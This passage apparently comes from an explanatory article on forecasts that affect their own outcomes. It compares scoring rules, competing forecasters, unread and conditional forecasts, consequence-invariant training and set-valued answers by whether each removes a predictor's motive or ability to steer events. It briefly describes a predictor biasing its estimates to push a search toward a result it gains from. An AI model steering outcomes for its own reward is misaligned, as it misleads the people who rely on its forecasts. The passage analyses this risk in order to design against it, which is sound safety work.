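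Steeper negative feedback can make the answer useless. Suppose f(p) = 1.8 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1, and people again react to the middle of the range. The only self-confirming forecast is still 0.6. But from a baseline of 0.5 the successive values are 0.8, 0.2, 1 and 0, so the system reports that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Heitzig points out that the smallest set covers everything only when no narrower one is self-consistent, so the width is somewhat informative. Still, a forecaster who announced 0.6 would have been right, and one who updated slowly could have found it. The design makes most sense under positive feedback, where there may be several correct forecasts and someone has to deal with the choice among them.

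It also needs a good estimate of how people would react to sets that nobody has ever announced, because each event reveals the reaction to only one report. Heitzig suggests that a predictor like that of Bengio and colleagues could estimate these reactions, while a separate search computes the set. The predictor must then get no training signal from which set the search finds. Otherwise it could learn to bias its estimates to steer the search toward a set it gains from.

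### Motive, influence and choice

Reshaped scoring rules, competition, consequence-invariant training, and Boeken and colleagues' penalty for inaccuracy alone all let the forecast affect the event but try to ensure that the forecaster gains nothing by steering it. Boeken and colleagues' other remedy, rewarding good results, keeps an incentive to steer but tries to direct it toward those results.

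Unread forecasts and conditional forecasts each remove only part of a predictor's influence. An unread forecast can't affect the events used to score it, but it still affects people when the operator releases it. A conditional forecast can't affect what follows a given response, but it can affect which response people choose. Set-valued answers don't reduce the influence, but they remove the predictor's choice among answers. The Scientist AI moves that choice to a program with published criteria.

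The table shows the announced forecast under each design in the example, where the baseline is 0.5 and p* is 0.6. The competition row assumes that the public reacts to the average forecast.

| Design | What it removes | Gain of 0.3 | Gain of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, Brier loss | Nothing | 0.675 | 0.581 |
| Reshaped rule, K = 30 | Most of the motive | 0.614 | 0.592 |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Influence on scored events | 0.5 | 0.5 |
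| Conditional forecasts | Influence within each response | One number per response | One number per response |
| Two competing forecasters | Motive | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Consequence-invariant training | Motive, with the choice made outside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Set-valued answers | Choice | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.63 |
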